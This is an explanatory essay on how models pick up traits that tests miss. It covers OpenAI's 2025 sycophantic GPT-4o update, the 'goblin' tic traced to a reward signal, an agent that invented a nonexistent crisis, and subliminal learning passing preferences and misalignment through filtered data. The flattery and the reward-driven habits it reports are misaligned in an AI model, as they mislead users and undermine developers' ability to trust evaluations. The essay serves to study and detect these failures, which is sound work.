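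The scenarios can contain stereotypes, especially if a model writes them. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026), a Gemini model generated 1,264 scenarios about norms in five countries. Evaluators from those cultures checked 100 of them and found 96% plausible but only 90% free of stereotypes. Most of the problems were in the roles given to Japanese women. Local reviewers should therefore check both scenarios in each pair before a developer uses it, including whether the norm stops applying in the second.

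Even a well-made pair tests only one custom. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises the taarof benchmark for covering too little of Iranian culture. The criticism is fair if someone presents the score as a measure of general cultural knowledge. But a narrow test helps in finding unnoticed failures, because local reviewers can agree on the expected reply before anyone sees the model's.

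## A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Its formal tests had mostly gone well, but the updated model was too agreeable for almost anyone. It flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy.

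*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In one mild example, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users started complaining almost immediately. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

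The rollback only partly solved the problem because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

Altman and other leaders had received a warning in March, in emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. These people were delighted with the product, so a search for complaints would not have found them.

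### How user ratings may have changed the training

The update combined several adjustments, including new ways to use feedback from users, more recent data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

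An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a poor business idea, and the model can answer frankly or flatter the user. The primary signal scores the frank answer 3 points higher, but three training changes each shift the balance 1.2 points towards flattery.

| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points |
| Any one | 1.8 points |
| Any two | 0.6 points |
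| All three | −0.6 points |

The model therefore learns to give frank answers when any two of the changes are applied, and flattering answers when all three are. A team that tests the changes one at a time will find that the frank answer scores higher every time. To notice the danger, the team would have to measure how much each change reduces the frank answer's lead.

If a reward model scores flattering answers even slightly higher than others, flattering answers can become much more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a simple way to use a reward model, in which the language model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are flattering and that the reward model always scores these slightly above the rest. If the program keeps the best of 16 answers, it will pick a flattering one about 81% of the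 time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not give the weights of the reward signals or report testing the update with each change removed in turn. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The system prompt may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

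### What each check measured

The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. However, a test that grades only the solution to an equation does not detect whether the model also flatters the user.

A test for sycophancy has to vary what the user seems to believe. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it, and excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. A developer can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist ran a small test like this on a recent version of ChatGPT. When she suggested that social media had made people happier, it agreed "with part of that". When she suggested the opposite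 in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes".

OpenAI could have built such a test before April 2025, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But it would have missed some sycophancy, such as praise for a bad café idea when the user has stated no false belief.

The safety evaluations covered misuse by malicious users and high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan or a family quarrel is not malicious, and the question does not look dangerous. The harm comes from the model agreeing with the user, which the evaluations did not measure.

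The A/B test gave the most misleading result. Several versions reached this stage, and the one that employees called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

This success was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the A/B test partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it by the same kind of rating and by which answers users preferred in side-by-side comparisons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the company had also trained GPT-4o updates on millions of such preferences. If training teaches a model to flatter users into approving of its answers, a test that measures approval will record an improvement.

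The test also compared HH with the version already in use. If that version was sycophantic too, the comparison could not reveal the fault they shared. Each update in a series can win this kind of test while making the model a little more flattering.

The size of the test also mattered. Suppose that one user in 10,000 recognises the flattery as a fault and complains about it publicly. A test with 50,000 users would produce five such complaints, while a release to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week could produce 50,000. OpenAI gave that weekly figure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, where it also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Praise that pleases a user on the first day can become irritating or harmful over several weeks.

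OpenAI's expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

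Both accounts can be true if this discussion never became part of the official test results, but the remedy depends on what the testers knew. If they felt only a vague unease, OpenAI needed a better way to identify its cause. But if they had already named the problem, they had noticed the failure, and OpenAI needed to give their warning more weight.

### Whether to trust a tester's impression

The update had good test results, but some testers had doubts that they could not support with numbers. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

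In this case there were good reasons to listen to the testers, apart from the weakness of the A/B test. They were experienced model designers who judged the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. They also talked to the model for a long time. A person may think nothing of a single compliment but will probably become suspicious after receiving 30 in an afternoon.

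But impressions are often vague. An engineer cannot tell from "slightly off" what to fix, and another tester may not be able to reproduce the feeling. People also dislike changes for reasons that have little to do with quality. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes how, after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users complained that it had lost the rapport they had built with GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5 was less sycophantic and, according to experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted, safer. Users are not expert testers, but their reaction shows that a model can seem worse to people even when it has improved.

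Hindsight may also make the testers look more reliable than they are. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, but in its account it described testers' doubts about only the one that failed. The testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The sycophantic March version also reached users, so either the testers did not object to it or OpenAI released it despite their objections.

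Suppose 5 of 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of the faulty updates and 19 of the 95 sound ones. The testers' detection rate is 80% and their false alarm rate is 20%, but only 4 of their 23 warnings, or 17%, concern a faulty update. If a company cancelled every update that drew a warning, it would discard 19 sound ones. It would lose much less by delaying each of the 23 for a day or two to investigate.

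A developer can investigate with a blind comparison, giving the old and new versions the same 20 prompts and hiding which version wrote each answer. A tester who suspects flattery picks the more flattering answer in each pair. A tester who was only guessing would pick the new version at least 15 times about 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a real difference. The developer still has to decide whether the difference is a fault, but it can discuss specific answers and build a larger test from them.

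### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users try certain updates early and comment on them
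- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

The sycophancy tests are the easiest of these to verify. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower is better). OpenAI also began measuring sycophancy in A/B tests. In early results, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

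OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same method produced both the reward and the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to produce answers that the grader scored well, much as GPT-4o had learned to produce answers that users liked. The reductions are relative to GPT-4o, which was unusually flattering, so they don't show how common sycophancy still is.

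Two studies from outside the company support the general direction. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions both in its summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

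OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners gave early feedback after trying the model on real tasks before its release in April 2026. This resembles the promised early trial, although partners may differ from ordinary users. OpenAI also simulated long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance and graded every answer, which can reveal problems that build up gradually. But it counted answers that broke its safety policies, so it could miss excessive praise, which does not necessarily break one.

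OpenAI now also has behaviour tests that can block the use of a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could widely use it as a coding agent. However, OpenAI introduced these evaluations after a security incident and because the model could carry out cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence of how the company would treat an update that was merely too flattering.

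OpenAI does announce subtle changes. An entry for 28 May 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a new response style for GPT-5.5 Instant, with fewer overly long answers and fewer bullet points. The entry lists the improvements and the removal of a writing feature, but no known limitations of the new style.

The promise to stop a launch because of testers' impressions is much harder to verify, since an update that never launches usually leaves no public record. The commercial pressure to launch remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had done very well on measures that included whether users came back daily.

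### An agent system with 4,286 tests

Some evidence from a much smaller system suggests that regular use can reveal faults that automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes Wu's personal assistant, in which language models carry out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and sending Wu summaries. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automated indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

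The system had 4,286 unit tests, each checking a small piece of code, and 827 other checks. The tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu found roughly 70% of the failures by reading what the system had sent. Some of these were found in a weekly 30-minute session in which Wu used the assistant without changing any code and looked for unnecessary alerts, delays, thin content and poor answers. Wu reports that the sessions found more than the automated checks did, but does not separate what they found from what everyday use found.

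In one incident, a damaged character in a note caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up where the system expected notes. The model meant to find patterns in the notes wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Each part of the system had done what its programmer intended, so tests of the separate parts did not detect the failure. A reader who followed the news could recognise the analysis as false.

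In addition, 67 of the checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check did not detect. Planted errors can therefore test automated checks as well as human reviewers.

Wu's sample contains only failures that the tests had missed, because a fault that a test caught early never became an incident. The 70% therefore does not show that people find more faults than tests do. Even if the tests had stopped 500 other faults during those weeks, far more than Wu found, the sample would contain the same 22 incidents. The figure of 4,286 also dates from after the last incident, so fewer tests were probably running during the earlier ones. Wu, who built the system and was its user, may also have read its messages more attentively than most people would.

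The study is better evidence that tests and regular use find different faults. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover that kind of problem at all. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

Many discoveries began with a remark such as "this digest looks shallow", which is as vague as those of OpenAI's testers. Wu traced the failure to its cause before fixing it and, where possible, wrote a check for every place where the same mistake could occur. Wu also has a language model criticise the previous day's messages. The model has found real faults, including an invented claim, but it once reported that a text was incomplete when nothing was missing.

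## How ChatGPT came to favour the word goblin

Wu found many faults by reading the assistant's messages every day. Regular use also gave the first hint of an odd habit in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's staff could not be sure that anything had changed until they counted how often the word "goblin" appeared in a great many answers.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often.

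No single mention of a goblin was an error. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The second phrase would not mislead someone who wants to clean an oven, and a reviewer comparing two answers may well prefer the livelier one.

A single reviewer would also struggle to notice the rise. OpenAI did not publish how often the word appeared, but suppose it went from 1 in 1,000 answers to 2.75 in 1,000. A reviewer who read 200 answers from each version would have an 82% chance of seeing no goblins in the old version's answers and a 58% chance of seeing none in the new version's. A program that searched 100,000 answers from each version would find the word in about 100 of the old answers and 275 of the new ones, far too big a difference to be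 luck.

The search was easy because somebody had already named the word. A program that compared how often every word was used would find thousands of changes, most of them harmless ("pumpkin" presumably rises every October). Even knowing which word to check, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time. It traced the cause only a few months later, when both staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

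### From the word to a reward signal

At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". When OpenAI split GPT-5.4's responses by personality, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

With invented totals of 100,000 responses and 300 mentions, those percentages work out as follows.

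| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,500 | 97,500 |
| Mentions of "goblin" | 200 | 100 |
| Mentions per 1,000 responses | 80 | 1.03 |

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest, whatever the real totals were. Dividing 66.7 by 2.5 gives only 27, because that compares Nerdy responses with the average for all responses, which the Nerdy ones raise.

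OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That is fair, but the uneven spread doesn't show that training was the cause. A model that follows an instruction to be playful will probably use more creature metaphors anyway, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to search outputs the model had written during reinforcement learning, and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because fairy tales often mention goblins and may also earn high scores for unrelated reasons. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

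The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not outputs, and OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to arise by chance. The true probability of a chance result is somewhat higher, because OpenAI picked out this signal after looking at others. Chance is still a poor explanation, because the signal also belongs to the one setting where the goblins were concentrated.

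It is less clear what exactly the signal rewarded. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout than one without, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness, with the goblin along for the ride. One could test this by replacing "little goblin" with "little nuisance" in the same answer and scoring both versions. OpenAI reports no such test. It did later find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which fits a reward for whimsical creatures in general better than a reward for one word. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

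OpenAI also does not explain where the scores came from. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators who ranked playful responses highly, but OpenAI's account mentions only a reward signal, which could equally have come from a model following written instructions.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only when training the model with the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was limited to that prompt, staff tracked how often the model mentioned creatures with and without it as training progressed. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

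In the invented example, a fourfold rise would take Nerdy responses from 20 mentions per 1,000 to 80, and the others from about 0.26 to 1.03. Nobody would notice the second increase, which is less than one extra goblin in 1,000 answers. But the other responses are 39 times as numerous, so they contain a third of all the mentions. The Nerdy rate is 78 times the other rate both before and after the rise, so a high concentration in one setting doesn't show that a habit has stayed there.

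The word could spread because the model uses the same weights in every setting, so training that makes a word more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. A different reward signal could in principle have raised both rates, but OpenAI's comparison of outputs identified only the Nerdy signal. A direct test would have been to train one copy of the model with that signal and one without it, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

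The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some model outputs for supervised fine-tuning. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. In the invented example, if Nerdy users had moved to the other settings, their 200 goblins would have fallen to about three and the total would have fallen by 66%. OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4's goblins after the change. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

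OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. In Codex, where employees noticed the goblins at once, it added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). An instruction like this suppresses the word only while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who want the creatures back. OpenAI's account doesn't report how often a model trained after the changes to the reward and data mentions creatures, so it doesn't show how well those changes worked.

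### A preference with no word to count

Every step of the investigation relied on a program that could search for a word. No particular word identified the flattery in the GPT-4o update, and the same is true of most preferences that a reward signal might teach.

Suppose the Nerdy reward had instead favoured answers that take the user's premise for granted. For example, when someone asks why a new website design drove customers away, the model lists reasons without asking whether the design had anything to do with it. No search term finds such answers, so OpenAI would have needed an LLM judge to label them. Suppose also that the habit rises from 1 to 2.75 in 1,000 answers, as before, and that the judge flags 80% of answers with the habit and 2% of answers without it.

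| Per 100,000 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the habit | 100 | 275 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 220 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 1,995 |
| All flags | 2,078 | 2,215 |

The habit has grown by 175%, but the number of flags has grown by less than 7%. A difference of 137 flags is only about twice the typical chance variation in samples of this size. The comparison of outputs within a task would be weakened in the same way, because most outputs in the "with" group would not have the habit.

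Somebody would also have had to guess the habit before describing it to the judge. Users might have helped by complaining about it, as they did about the overfamiliar tone, but people rarely complain when a model agrees with their premise. Two recent methods try to remove the need to guess. One describes what a reward model favours, and the other describes what a set of human preferences contains.

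### Argo

OpenAI published the first of these a month before the goblin account. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Argo, a system that searches for a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) that leads an LLM judge to the same choices as a given reward model. A rubric that does this is a readable approximation of what the reward model scores highly.

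In each round of the search, a language model writes many candidate rubrics. An LLM judge applies each one to pairs of answers, and the program measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones, and a summary of what worked goes into the instructions for the next round.

To measure the match, Argo uses probabilities. If the reward model gives answer A a probability *p* of being the better one, and the judge gives it *q*, the penalty for that pair is

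*p* ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

When the reward model is 80% in favour of A, the penalty is zero for a judge that is also 80% in favour of A, 0.19 for an undecided judge, and 0.83 for a judge that is only 20% in favour. Argo looks for the rubric with the lowest average penalty, and avoiding confident disagreements lowers that average more than settling close calls does.

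Sodhi and colleagues applied this method to two reward models. One was trained on judgements by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other on judgements by experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The ordinary users' rubric put relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise, which a word count would miss. The experts' rubric penalised invented details and claims of actions the model had not taken, such as "email sent". The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so some of the difference between the rubrics may come from the material rather than the people.

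A third reward model compared web pages that had the same content but different designs. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model ranked the better-looking page higher even though that page's buttons were broken. A person who saw only pictures of the pages could easily make the same choice.

Sodhi and colleagues checked the rubrics on pairs that Argo had not used in the search. For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's choices reached about 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Rubrics fitted to the users' own votes reached about 64%, probably because individual votes are noisy and the reward model smooths them out.

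An accuracy of 76% leaves about one pair in four unexplained, and a rare quirk can easily go unnoticed among them. Suppose that a preference for creatures decides 3 of every 1,000 of a reward model's choices. Adding the line "prefers goblins" to a rubric could then raise its accuracy from 76.0% to 76.3% at most, so the search would gain almost nothing by keeping the line. The check also tests a rubric as a whole, so it doesn't show that each line is true. One could test a line by deleting it and seeing whether the agreement falls. As Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that removing an unwanted criterion and training on the edited rubric gives a better model.

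### What's in My Human Feedback?

The second method can be used before anyone trains a reward model. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examine the preference data, which consists of pairs of answers that people chose between. They separate what a dataset can measure from what its annotators preferred. If no pair contains one answer that uses the word "goblin" and one that does not, the data cannot reveal any preference about the word.

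First, a program turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, each of which is at this stage only a direction in the embedding space. About four features are active for any one pair.

To interpret each feature, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong, and GPT-5 describes how the two answers differ, for instance "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the smaller model's judgments correlate with the feature, and on average about 20 of the 32 features pass. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when both answers are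 the same length.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven public datasets. The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
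| Reddit | Gives a witty joke instead of advice | +3 |

The sustainability result shows how annotators' preferences could mislead a reward model. Three quarters of the annotators in that dataset placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model might learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

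The datasets also contradict one another. Flippant jokes help an answer on LMArena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix such datasets, which makes it hard to tell what the mixture rewards.

In five datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. In a separate test of 5,000 cases, one of a pair's four active features matched the annotator's own written reason in 60.4% of cases. Four randomly chosen inactive features matched in 33.3%, so some descriptions are broad enough to fit cases where the feature is inactive. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features helpful, which shows that the descriptions make sense to experts but not that they are accurate.

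On LMArena, the aversion to refusals came largely from pairs in which one answer rightly declined a harmful request and the other complied. In the most convincing test, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. The swap raised the reward model's score on a set of safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and hardly changed its other scores. The feature had therefore identified the examples that were harming the reward model, though Movva and colleagues did not use the new reward model to train a chatbot.

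The method would probably have missed the goblins. With only 32 features per dataset, a word that turns up in a few answers per thousand is unlikely to get its own. When the researchers used 128 features, they found 72 distinct ones in Community Alignment instead of 24, though many of the additional features were redundant. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings rarely capture whether an answer is right. The method therefore can't detect when annotators favour convincing mistakes.

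This method has an advantage over asking a language model what people seem to prefer. An earlier method that did so proposed general principles, such as answering the question directly, and missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. Argo's rubrics also come from a language model, so they may favour criteria that sound like sensible grading advice. A developer who suspects a narrow quirk would do better to apply either method separately to each reward signal and each personality setting. Creature metaphors would have been much more common in data from the Nerdy setting alone, and the search would have been more likely to report them.

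### A preference for owls hidden in numbers

If developers identify an unwanted preference, they can delete every training example that shows it, as OpenAI did with the creature words. But in *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a preference can survive in data that never mentions it.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers, with results such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded anything that did not fit a strict format, so no words remained. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, the same model without the instruction about owls, on these numbers.

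When asked, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), compared with 12% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. Training on just any numbers therefore does not explain the preference. The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

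Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher models to students. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. A student trained on these solutions began to give harmful answers, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

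The researchers checked the data for hints of owls that the filter might have missed. They read many examples themselves and found none. They also asked language models to classify the data, but this did not work reliably. When they put the numbers into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the trait.

A control using different models as teacher and student was more informative than these failed searches. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had carried a meaning, however obscure, any capable model might have learned it. Transfer between different models did occur with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same weights. The signal therefore seems to be a pattern that affects only models with the same starting weights as the teacher.

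Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. The owl preference shifts the teacher's weights slightly, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. A student trained to imitate those numbers adjusts its own weights to reproduce the changes. The researchers prove that, if teacher and student start with identical weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. Real training takes many steps, so the proof does not predict which traits will pass or how strongly.

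### What later experiments found

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than number sequences. The researchers told copies of GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had these "teacher" models paraphrase sentences about unrelated topics such as microscopes. An LLM judge discarded every paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed any reference to the animal. "Student" models trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. For eagles, the increase was 11 points.

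They then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The students still chose dolphins 18 percentage points more often. So a developer could keep only criticism of dolphins and still pass on the preference. However, the effect was tiny for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. People also checked only the paraphrases that a second judge had flagged.

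Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights are public. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how complex a change it can make. A preference for an animal passed between models most strongly at intermediate ranks, though the best rank differed between animals. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

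The system prompt used in testing also mattered. In one experiment, a Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, it named them in 13%, close to the 9% for a model without this training. A developer who tested only without the prompt would have concluded that the student had picked up almost none of the preference.

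This is a good reason to doubt that subliminal learning is common in ordinary development, but it doesn't explain away the original results. Much of the evidence, including Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases, comes from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. It is still unknown whether the effect occurs in the full-scale training of a commercial chatbot.

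When the meaning of the training examples doesn't reveal the preference, one can try to work out which examples caused it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each number pushed a student model towards a given answer. In one Qwen model, the 10% of tokens with the highest estimates were enough to transmit the whole preference for dogs. For elephants, the same method separated the tokens responsible from the rest much less clearly, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for the difference. Dropping entire sequences worked worse than ignoring single tokens, probably because the few influential tokens are scattered over many sequences. To use these methods, one must already know which animal to test for.

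Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each, and record how the weights change. Skills that a task requires should change the weights by very different amounts from one dataset to the next, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them in much the same way each time.

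Suppose that three datasets shift the weights by 2, 6 and 10 units in a direction that represents coding skill, and by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units in a direction that represents a love of owls. The average shift is 6 for coding and 1 for owls, so the average alone would point to coding. Dividing each average by its variance (10.67 and 0.0067) gives about 0.6 for coding and 150 for owls. The actual method does this for all directions at once, by multiplying the average shift by the inverse of a matrix that records how the shifts vary.

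The researchers then amplify the change along the direction they found and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to mention the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction from the weights suppressed the preference for that animal with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

These tests used a single small Qwen model, and the researchers chose the animals themselves. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait isn't useful for the tasks. That might be true of goblins in code and mathematics, but it is hardly true in datasets where the model is supposed to be playful, because the skill and the habit increase together there.

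### Removing a preference by deleting words

GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples openly contained the word "goblin", so the model could learn it without a hidden channel. Deleting those examples was therefore sensible and probably helped. However, a word filter would miss "imp" if its list had only "goblin", and it would remove biology lessons if the list included "frog".

The owl experiment suggests that the examples left after filtering could still pass on some of the preference, because a model that favoured "goblin" wrote them. This should matter only if the next model starts from the same or nearly the same weights, as when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on its own outputs. OpenAI does not say how GPT-5.5's starting weights relate to those of the models that wrote its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether this contributed.

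A developer can avoid the question by discarding all the affected model's outputs and generating new ones with a model that never received the faulty reward. That costs more than running a filter, and it requires a record of which model wrote each example. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. The developer has to remove the faulty reward first, or the new model will learn the same preference and may express it with a creature that is not on the list.

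The developer can check whether filtering was enough by copying the control from the owl experiment. This means training one student on the filtered data and another on data from an unaffected model, then comparing how often each shows the preference under the system prompts customers will use. For goblins, the developer only needs to count how often the word appears in each student's output.

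## Checking answers when the answer key is wrong or missing

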